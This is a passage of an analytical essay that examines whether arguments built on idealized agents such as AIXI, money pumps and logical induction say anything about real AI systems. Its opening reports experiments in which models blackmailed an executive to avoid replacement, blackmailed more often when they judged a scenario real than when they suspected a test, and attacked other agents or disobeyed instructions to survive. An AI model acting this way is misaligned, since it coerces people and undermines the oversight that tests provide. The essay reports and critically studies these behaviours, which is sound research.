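Anthropic researchers found more elaborate behaviour in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). In one fictional scenario, a model that handled a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The scenario was contrived and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the trials where it concluded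 that it was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that tests could underestimate the problem when models recognize them, although models' statements about their beliefs may be unreliable.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests resource-seeking in a simulated world where models need energy to survive. When energy was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents for it at rates above 80 percent. The share of agents that obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure fell from 100 to 33 percent when the route crossed a lethal zone. The models may have worked out that survival was useful, or they may have imitated the many stories and games in their training data in which characters fight for food. Imitation should weaken in situations that don't resemble a familiar story, so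 the two explanations predict different behavior there.

These experiments are evidence that some trained systems avoid shutdown or take resources from others under some conditions, which the theorems can't establish. They don't confirm the theorems, because the same behaviour could come from imitation or ambiguous instructions, and the rates vary too much with the wording to match any fixed count of end states. They also don't show that the models would try to disempower humanity. That would require evidence about how much power the models seek when they have other ways to achieve their goals, and how much harm they would do to get it.

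## Ideal rational agents and bounded ones

Many arguments about future AI start from a perfectly rational agent rather than from experiments on particular systems. This agent knows every consequence of its beliefs and always chooses the option with the highest expected value. Authors who use it to forecast how very capable AI will behave need evidence that agents become more like it as they improve, and the best-known ideal agents differ from real ones in more than speed.

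### Hutter's definition of AIXI

AIXI is the most complete model of this kind. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) introduced it and argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over m cycles without being told how the environment works.

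Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

1. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. U is a universal machine, which can run any program, and it turns q and the agent's actions into observations and rewards. Programs that contradict what has already happened drop out.
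2. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple hypotheses count for more.
3. The agent adds up the rewards in each possible future and weights the total by the programs that predict that future.
4. It takes the action with the highest weighted total, on the assumption that it will choose in the same way in every later cycle.

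Suppose that in the last cycle only two programs are left, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Going left earns 1 if the shorter program is true, going right earns 5 if the longer one is true, and either choice earns nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, so AIXI goes right even though it assigns the shorter program a higher probability.

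No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and by Turing's theorem no program can identify all of them. Hutter called this incomputability the model's major drawback. He also described a version limited to programs of at most l bits and t steps, but it needs roughly t·2^l steps per cycle. Later researchers built an approximation that learned to play tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man by trial and error. It uses a much narrower class of hypotheses and samples possible futures instead of examining them all.

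An agent that nobody can build might still be the limit that better and better programs approach. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent is useless as a guide to practical research unless it is at least limit computable, meaning that some ordinary program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They prove that AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, as Hutter usually defines it, is not limit computable. One obstacle is that it is hard to establish that two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts any choice within a small fixed margin of the best, and calculates future reward slightly differently, is limit computable, so real programs can approach this slightly imperfect agent even though they cannot approach the perfect one.

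### A world that cannot contain the agent

AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. A robot run by AIXI could learn that some actions lead to low rewards, but it could not represent an action as destroying the computer that chooses its actions, because AIXI's formula assumes that it will go on choosing as before.

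This fails the third check, on who else is given the same idealized ability. AIXI has more computing power than any computer could have, but its environment doesn't. Giving more computing power to the agent alone makes the mismatch worse.

Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, even if none of AIXI's hypotheses is true. If AIXI gives another predictor an initial weight of 2^(−100), AIXI's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits, however many predictions they make. But the known guarantees about AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

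One remedy is to give the environment the same power as the agent. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves use the oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who could predict a definite move would beat it, so the only stable prediction gives each move a probability of one-third. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such an oracle in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy. The class also includes the best strategies for agents who are unsure which of its members they face. Ideal agents in this class can therefore assign nonzero probability to each other's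 strategies, and the construction is limit computable.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think highly of this approach but name one serious limitation. The agent still has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. They also examine a simpler repair, in which AIXI uses one universal model to predict both its own actions and everything else. For a very simple environment where the reward copies the agent's last action, they prove that there is some sequence of actions on which the model never reliably learns this rule. However, this is a worst-case result, like the theorems about arbitrary distributions, because the sequence comes from an imaginary adversary and the agent might never choose it.

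Where a theorist draws the boundary around an agent can change what the agent does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as part of the world. Suppose two copies of an AI each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to refuse, because each copy gets more by refusing whatever the other does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from refusing, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, so anyone who argues that perfectly rational AIs would or would not cooperate has to specify which ideal of rationality they mean.

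### Biases that AIXI never unlearns

AIXI's beliefs depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. For pure prediction, this choice hardly matters in the long run, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a second paper by Leike and Hutter (2015), proves that AIXI has no such guarantee.

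For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, we can define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter choose a programming language in which this environment has a very short program. As long as the agent follows the policy, the hypothesis that it is in this environment makes exactly the same predictions as the normal hypotheses, so no evidence can count against it.

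Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent assigns the threat a probability of about 99 percent. Its expected reward for disobeying is then less than 0.01, even if disobeying would bring the maximum reward in a normal world. AIXI therefore keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. In a task that gives one point for each correct prediction, the same threat can keep AIXI following a policy that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time. The threat does not deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the punishment comes later.

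In the earlier example with 300 facts, unlimited data made a learner's inductive bias irrelevant. But AIXI's bias can last forever, because it determines which data the agent collects. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has already calculated correctly, given its beliefs, that disobedience isn't worth the risk.

One of the best-known results about AIXI is Hutter's proof that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove in the same paper that this property doesn't distinguish AIXI, because every policy is Pareto optimal. For each policy, there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the others.

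They regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, and the theorem doesn't imply that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary one. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language for this purpose. Making the agent explore more would weaken its biases, but an agent that explores enough has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

### The malign universal prior

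Solomonoff induction weights programs by length and ignores how long they take to run. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that this leaves it open to manipulation by reasoning agents inside its hypotheses. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument.

1. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a place from which to read the program's output.
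2. Intelligent beings in this universe work out that it is simple, so its output carries weight with anyone who uses Solomonoff induction.
3. They look for important decisions that people in other universes make in this way, and arrange for their output to match everything those people have observed so far.
4. At the decisive moment they change the output, to bring about the decision they want.

How much each program influences the prediction depends on their relative lengths. If the shortest honest program has 1,000 bits and the program with the scheming beings has 990, the second has 1,024 times the weight and almost completely controls the prediction. If the second has 1,010 bits, it has about a thousandth of the honest program's weight. Xu argues that the second program doesn't need to be longer to include an instruction to turn malicious, because the beings decide to do this for their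 own reasons.

The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the beings live inside a computable program and so can't compute the universal prior. At best they can work out how people would use some practical substitute. But a practical substitute would favour programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe before making a prediction is extremely slow. The beings can therefore influence only the universal prior, which nobody uses.

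A commenter replied that theorists often reason about ideal cases first and correct for the differences later. Nostalgebraist answered that "not all idealizations are created equal", because a small departure from the ideal has a small effect in some problems but changes the result completely in others, as with Norton's singular limits. Nostalgebraist suspected that this problem is the second kind. If the beings can only approximate the prior, their approximate prior contains beings who use a cruder approximation, and so on, and nobody has worked out where this series leads. The commenter thought rough models of the deeper levels might be enough, because some chess programs play well even when they assume that later moves are random. Neither had a formal model that could settle the matter.

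Others have moved part of the way towards Christiano. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, writes that he had assumed Solomonoff induction would give the possibility of such a simulation exactly the weight it deserves. He came to think that it might give too much, because it doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, an observation might come from anywhere, including the middle of a star, so a hypothesis that singles out decision makers gains an advantage. Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the scheming universe would have to be simple, develop life fairly early, have enormous computing power to spare and contain beings who care a great deal about other universes. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler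 argument*, thinks Solomonoff induction isn't essential and that a more general argument works without it.

For real systems, the argument is at most a reason to look for a related problem. No trained network simulates a universe from its beginning to predict the next word. A trained network might contain a faster reasoning process with goals of its own, which some participants in the debate regard as the practical version of the worry. Whether training produces such a process is a separate question.

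### An agent that simulates its successor

Enough computing power can also eliminate a question. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent designs a successor at least as capable as itself. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, it never has to trust a mind it can't predict.

Suppose instead that the agent and its successor can each perform 10^12 steps before each decision. Simulating one of the successor's decisions would use all of the agent's steps, and simulating a successor ten times as fast would take ten times as many steps as the agent has. The agent therefore needs more general grounds for trust. The programmers of Deep Blue had such grounds, since they expected it to win games even though they couldn't predict its moves. Yudkowsky adds the requirement that the agent approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

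Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is good, and its successor works the same way. The agent would like to prove that everything its successor can prove is true. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove this about itself. The agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation has to be weaker than the last. Slow computers can't be the cause, because the problem remains even if the agent has unlimited time to search for proofs. The cause may still be the reliance on formal proof, and Yudkowsky allows that agents who reason with probabilities might not face the problem.

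Because of Löb's theorem, an agent can do worse when it has more time to think. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. It looks for a proof that taking the 5 would leave it with more money than taking the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. With a short search it finds no proof and takes the 10, but a long enough search always finds a proof, so the agent takes the 5.

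The reason is that the agent can prove a statement that seems absurd: "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing." Suppose this statement has a proof. The agent would find the proof and take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. Löb's theorem says that when we can prove this about a statement, the statement does have a proof. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5, which leaves it with 5 dollars less than it could have had.

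A different program on the same computer could take the 10, so the best achievable result hasn't fallen. The result gets worse only because of how this program uses the extra time, as with best-of-n sampling.

### Money pumps and expected utility

AIXI maximizes expected reward by definition. According to a separate argument, any sufficiently capable agent will become an expected-utility maximizer, meaning it will always pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed utility function. If correct, the argument would justify an assumption that many theorists make about advanced AI, including some who study power-seeking.

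The argument relies on money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. It starts with an apple and swaps it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple. It has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat the process. Training and competition penalize sure losses, so according to the argument they will remove the preferences that cause them. Tarsney mentions this as a possible justification for his assumption about agents but is sceptical of it.

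Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem supports the conclusion. Avoiding circular preferences is not enough to give an agent a utility function. Its preferences must also be complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone might be unable to choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still be unable to choose if the Paris job paid 100 euros more. Their preferences are incomplete, because if they were indifferent between the two jobs, the extra money would settle the choice.

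A trader might try to exploit this gap in the person's preferences. The person has the Paris job with the 100-euro bonus and accepts a swap for the Rome job, since they don't prefer either. They then accept a swap for the Paris job without the bonus, for the same reason, and have lost 100 euros. Thornley proposes that the person never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, they refuse the second swap and avoid the loss while keeping the gap. Avoiding sure losses therefore doesn't require a utility function.

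Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the view that rational choices depend only on the options that remain. On this view, a person shouldn't refuse Paris today because of an offer they turned down yesterday. This may be right about rationality, but it gives little reason to expect training to remove a rule that depends on past offers. A computer can easily keep a record of those offers, and an agent loses nothing by using it.

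Wentworth and David Lorell give a stronger reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They compare an agent with gaps in its preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose the next offer is equally likely to give the first member 3 points and take 1 from the second, or to do the reverse. The committee would veto either offer. But if the members agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each gains 1 point on average. The agent therefore has a reason to fill the gap, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. This requires an agent that can foresee such offers and commit to accepting them, and gaps may survive where a member's expected gains don't outweigh its expected losses.

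In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales also rejects the argument from exploitation, though he thinks the way it fails can teach us how to model advanced AI. A money pump needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences and can offer each swap in the right order. An agent that never meets such a trader has no need to protect itself from one. The third check applies here too, because the argument assumes an opponent with every opportunity to exploit the agent, while a real environment may offer very few.

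We also can't predict much about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it has a utility function unless we know what the function is about. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches and 0 to all others. To predict that an AI will seek resources, we have to show that it has consistent preferences about things such as money or the state of the world. Training might well produce such preferences in systems that carry out long projects, but money-pump arguments don't establish that it does.

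### Logical omniscience and a digit of π

An agent can have a good utility function and still not know enough mathematics to use it. Suppose someone offers a $9 ticket that pays $100 if the 10^20th decimal digit of π is a 7. Nobody has calculated this digit. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a 10 percent probability and value the ticket at about $10.

An ideal agent can't be uncertain about a digit of π. The definition of π fixes the digit, and the standard rules of probability require certainty about whatever follows from one's beliefs, so the agent must give one digit a probability of 100 percent and the others zero. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience. Anyone without it can suffer a sure loss of the kind that money-pump arguments warn about. If the digit is 7, a person who charges 11 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars on a 7 is certain to lose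 89 dollars, and a buyer who has calculated the digit would know it.

Unlimited computation would provide the digit, but it wouldn't provide all of mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If one starts with an inconsistent assignment and updates it whenever a new proof appears, the probabilities can swing back and forth forever, because none of the hypotheses behind the assignment is correct. A model with logical omniscience therefore leaves out both the time it takes to calculate and the question of how to judge a mathematical claim before anyone has proved it.

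### Free information and costly thought

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an ideal agent worse off on average. Let U(a) be the utility of action a, and let X be what the agent would learn. Then

E[ max over a of E(U(a) | X) ] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)].

The left side is what the agent expects if it looks before choosing, and the right side is what it expects if it chooses straight away. The proof uses the subset idea again, because an agent that has looked can still take the action it would have taken without looking.

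Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 100 dollars or lose 120. Its expected value is −10 dollars, so an agent without further information declines it and gets nothing. If the agent can find out the result in advance, it invests only when the result is good, and its expected gain is 50 dollars. The information is therefore worth 50 dollars, and its value could never be negative. The theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then chooses the best action. The baker who always subtracts twenty from the forecast doesn't do this, so a better forecast can leave the baker worse off.

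Real agents also use resources to get information, including by thinking. Buying the ticket on the digit of π without calculating the digit is worth 10 − 9 = 1 dollar on average. A buyer who first calculates the digit will buy the ticket only if it wins, which gives a 10 percent chance of a 91-dollar profit, or 9.10 dollars on average. The calculation is therefore worth 8.10 dollars.

| Cost of the calculation | Buy without calculating | Calculate first |
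|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | $9.10 |
| $5 | $1.00 | $4.10 |
| $8.10 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $20 | $1.00 | −$10.90 |

If the calculation costs more than 8.10 dollars, the careful procedure is worse. Calculating the 10^20th digit would cost vastly more than that, so a sensible person buys the ticket without calculating it. The statistician Leonard Savage likewise observed in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to obey the theory in full, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

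Good's theorem applies only to information that takes no time or other resources to gather and use, so it doesn't show that advanced AI will always investigate further before acting. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and resources that thinking uses. But deciding whether to think about something also takes thought, so an agent that evaluated every step this way, including the evaluations themselves, would never begin.

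### Moving closer to coherence

Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona find that people who can't be perfectly coherent can still benefit from becoming less incoherent, provided that they reduce their incoherence in the right way.

Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it will rain and 60 percent confident that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and always pay $1, so the buyer is sure to lose 20 cents. The table shows this sure loss for several pairs of beliefs, along with their inaccuracy, measured as the sum of the squared errors.

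| Confidence in rain and in no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 55% and 55% | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 50% and 50% | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 90% | None | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs, 50 percent each, reduces the sure loss and improves accuracy whatever the weather. With this measure of accuracy, the same holds for any number of beliefs. Going halfway brings part of the benefit, so the ideal is a good guide in this respect even for people who never reach it.

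The beliefs in the last row are also perfectly coherent, but if it rains, they are about three times as inaccurate as the incoherent ones, so becoming more coherent doesn't always make beliefs more accurate. The direct route also requires adjusting all the related beliefs together. Someone who fixes only one belief may run into the problem that the theory of the second best describes. An AI that becomes more consistent as it improves doesn't necessarily become more accurate, and its consistency is no evidence about whether its goals are good.

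### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different ideal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Instead of asking which action is best, they ask which program is best for a particular machine. If L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in environment E, then the bounded-optimal program is

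l* = arg max over l in L_M of V(l, M, E).

The score already accounts for time spent thinking, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. The designer can decide in advance how long the program should think about each problem, so the program avoids an endless regress of deliberating about how long to deliberate.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters as they arrive on a conveyor belt. Suppose a letter arrives every two seconds, and the designer can choose among three programs:

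| Time per letter | Accuracy on letters it reads | Share of all letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 90% | 90% |
| 2 seconds | 95% | 95% |
| 4 seconds | 99% | 49.5% |

The most accurate program is the worst choice, because it misses every second letter. On a machine twice as fast, it would be the best choice, with a score of 99 percent. The best achievable score never falls as the machine gets faster, but the program that achieves it can change completely. We may therefore learn little about the best program for a real machine by studying the best one for an unlimited machine.

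This definition removes the unrealistic assumption about the agent, but the designer now has to find the best of all possible programs, which is very hard. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. The number k must stay the same however complex the environment becomes.

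This standard makes it easier to build good agents out of simpler parts. If a method needs to know its deadline in advance but the deadline is unknown, a program can run the method for one second, then start again with two seconds, then four, and so on, keeping the last finished answer. The last finished run is always at least a quarter as long as the total time available, so a machine four times as fast makes up for the waste. But a factor of four can matter a great deal in practice, and the environment someone cares about may not be "sufficiently complex". Neither definition implies that training will find such a program, so a forecast that AI systems will be bounded optimal needs as much evidence as a forecast that they will be perfectly rational.

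### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Bounded optimality doesn't specify what to believe about a digit that nobody has calculated. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues offer a method that a computer could, in principle, carry out. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and its price on a given day is the probability the system assigns to the statement that day. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time.

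The system is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition replaces the requirement that nobody can ever make a sure profit from the agent's beliefs, which only a logically omniscient agent could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that satisfies the new condition. Each day it takes more traders into account and sets prices at which they can't gain much.

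Suppose the system has to price a long series of claims that some remote digit of π is a 7, each before anyone could calculate the digit. If it kept the price at 20 cents a share, a trader who sold one share every time would earn about 10 cents a share on average, without end. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents in the long run, as long as no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance. That price corresponds to a probability of 10%, which is sensible here but which a logically omniscient agent could not assign. If an efficient program can find a pattern in the digits, the prices eventually reflect it, often long before anyone could check the individual claims.

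These guarantees are about the long run, so they raise the question in the fourth check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone changes a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it remains a logical inductor. It could price every claim about a digit at 90 cents for the first million days and still satisfy the definition, because traders could make only a limited profit from those days. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about the price on the day someone has to decide whether to buy the ticket.

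The particular algorithm may do much better than the definition requires, but it is far too slow to run on interesting problems. It also doesn't choose which calculations are worth the computing time. A practical version would need a limit on the size of its errors after a given amount of computation, for the kinds of statements people want to use it on.

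## How to repair an argument that fails the checks

Logical induction has a long-run guarantee but no bound on its errors at any particular time. Supplying such a bound is one of five ways to repair an argument that relies on ideal conditions. The repairs that establish the most about real systems are usually the hardest to carry out.

The best repair is to prove the result for every level of the resource, not only the ideal one. In Norton's example of the falling object, air resistance of any strength keeps the speed below gt, so anyone who needs only an upper limit can use gt without measuring the resistance. The repaired argument will either have a less exact conclusion, as here, where gt may be far above the true speed, or need an extra condition. When Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, they had to assume instead that a change of reward can redirect the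 agent, and anyone applying their result has to check this for each kind of agent.

If a proof covers only the limit, its author can look for a finite bound in which every constant has a value. Readers can then put in realistic numbers, though the bound may be uninformative at those numbers. For example, Kalai and colleagues' bound on hallucination is informative with 100 million training examples but not with 10,000.

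Someone who has proved a result about all possible cases can try to prove it again for the class that matters. They need to define the class, give evidence that the real cases belong to it, and often write a new proof, because the hard cases in the old proof may fall outside the class. Nobody has done this for the claim that human-like AI cannot be learned, because nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour.

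Without a proof, researchers can measure at several levels and extrapolate, but the extrapolation needs error bars. In the earlier example of best-of-n sampling, the formula from Gao and colleagues with a = 1 and b = 0.25 predicts that the benefit of selection falls to zero at about 24 million answers per question. If b is uncertain by 10 percent in either direction, that point could be anywhere from 1.5 million to a billion answers. Even this range assumes that the formula holds well beyond the data.

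As a last resort, the author can drop the inference about real systems and keep the ideal case, which may still be useful as a guide to research. Shannon's exhaustive search could never play a game of chess, but it showed programmers that a machine could choose moves by searching a tree of possibilities.

### Varying the unrealistic assumptions

Before choosing a repair, it helps to use robustness analysis to find out which unrealistic assumptions a result depends on. *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?* (Fuller, 2025) traces this method to the biologist Richard Levins, who proposed in 1966 that modellers study the same problem with several models that share their realistic assumptions but differ in their unrealistic ones. If all the models lead to the same result, it probably comes from the assumptions they share.

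Fuller discusses a standard model of predators and prey:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP.

Suppose a farmer sprays a crop pest with an insecticide that also kills the pest's predators. The pests multiply at rate r and the predators die at rate m, while a measures how often predators attack and b how well they turn prey into offspring. When the populations are steady, there are P = r/a predators and V = m/(ab) pests. Spraying lowers r and raises m, so the farmer ends up with fewer predators and more pests.

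The table shows this for one set of numbers and for two variants of the model. In one variant, the pests have limited food. In the other, the predators compete for territory, so each predator dies sooner when there are many of them.

| Model | Pests before and after spraying | Predators before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 500, then 700 | 100, then 80 |
| Pests have limited food | 500, then 700 | 50, then 10 |
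| Predators compete for territory | 2,500, then 2,300 | 100, then 80 |

A modeller who tried only the first two models would conclude that spraying reliably increases the number of pests. But both models assume that predators don't interfere with each other, and if they interfere enough, spraying reduces the number of pests. The main objection to robustness analysis is that the variants may share a flaw like this, in which case their agreement proves little. The objection applies to the theorems about power-seeking. They make different assumptions about how agents choose, and all of them imply that agents tend to avoid shutdown. But they all count permuted goals equally, so their agreement is no evidence that the goals of real systems are distributed this way.

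Following the philosopher James Woodward, Fuller argues that the method is useful when several values of a quantity are equally realistic, but has little use when people already know the right one. Newton's theory would predict the wrong orbits with a different gravitational constant, but this doesn't count against the theory, because the constant has only one value. Similarly, if we know an AI project's computing budget, the model should use that number. Trying many possibilities makes sense for a future system's goals, because nobody knows what they will be.

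### How many bits agreement takes

Some arguments from unlimited computation need no repair. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how long it takes people and capable AI systems to coordinate, and published a final version of the analysis as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and different private information, and they exchange messages until

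Pr( |Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

for every objective fⱼ and every pair of agents i and k. In words, any two agents must very probably expect nearly the same score. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, nobody is trying to deceive anyone, and every message arrives intact.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method requires the agents to exchange at least on the order of

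M N² log(1/ε)

bits. A case with two agents and one objective shows why computing power doesn't help. Suppose a person and an AI each know a random number between 0 and 1 that the other doesn't, and the score is the average of the two. A message of ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so it can convey a number to within about a thousandth. With fewer bits, the other side is left with a wider range. The AI can't work out the missing digits, however long it thinks, because nothing it knows implies them.

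The assumption of unlimited computation is therefore conservative. Agents with unlimited computation could use any method that limited agents can use, with the same number of bits. Both sides get the extra power, but they are cooperating, so neither can use it against the other.

Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable follows from the bound only if there are exponentially many values and the agents have to settle each one separately. With 100 objectives, ten agents and an ε of about a thousandth, the formula gives 100,000 bits, leaving out a constant factor, or about 12 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. If many values follow from a few principles, agreement on the principles might settle them together. Some objectives also take less communication than the formula suggests. If N agents want the average of their private numbers, they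 can pass a running total down the line and send the answer back, which takes about 2N messages instead of N².

Research on narrower classes of problem confirms that agents can need much less communication. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines conditions that earlier papers placed on the agents' information. One is roughly that each agent's information adds less once the others' is known. Under these conditions, the agents need to exchange only a fixed number of bits, however large the problem is.

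Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement. It needs at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. In the example above, with δ equal to 0.1, the second term alone is about 10^21. The number of messages actually required to reach agreement could lie almost anywhere between this and the lower bound. For two agents with limited computing power, Nayebi calculates a figure with more than ten trillion digits, but this is also only an upper bound on what one procedure might need, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard. The usual way for rational agents to reach agreement is to keep announcing their opinions until these match. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* shows that this can take arbitrarily many bits even when a few would be enough.

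Another lower bound applies to agents who can learn about each other's beliefs only by drawing samples. If two agents' beliefs differ by ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover it. Nayebi considers a difference of about e^(−D), where D is the number of states. With 100 states, the agents would need roughly 10^43 samples, and Nayebi infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". But before the agents receive any private information, this difference changes the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 by less than one part in 10^43. The result is worrying only where a rare disaster matters far more than its effect on the average score.

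### Why complete knowledge of behaviour isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about human preferences also carries over to real systems. Their planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy, so the pair (p, R) fits a person's behavior if p(R) equals the person's actual policy π. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. To prove it for any R, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

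Three extreme accounts are especially easy to construct. For the woman who cycles to work, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for cycling | Reward for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rewards and always cycles | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

The second account makes everyone perfectly rational. If someone blunders in a game of chess, it implies that they wanted to blunder.

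A program that acts on the wrong account can do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about programs with no information about the true reward function. For any such program, there is some reward function for which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half that of the worst possible program.

A preference for simple accounts doesn't help, as a rough count of bits shows. Suppose the shortest description of the woman's whole policy takes a billion bits. Applying the planner to the rewards in any account that fits produces that policy, so no such account can be much shorter. The extreme accounts need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. A realistic account also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes more information, though they offer the claim as a conjecture. The reasoning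 about simplicity also assumes a reasonable programming language, while the one-line theorem depends on neither this assumption nor the conjecture.

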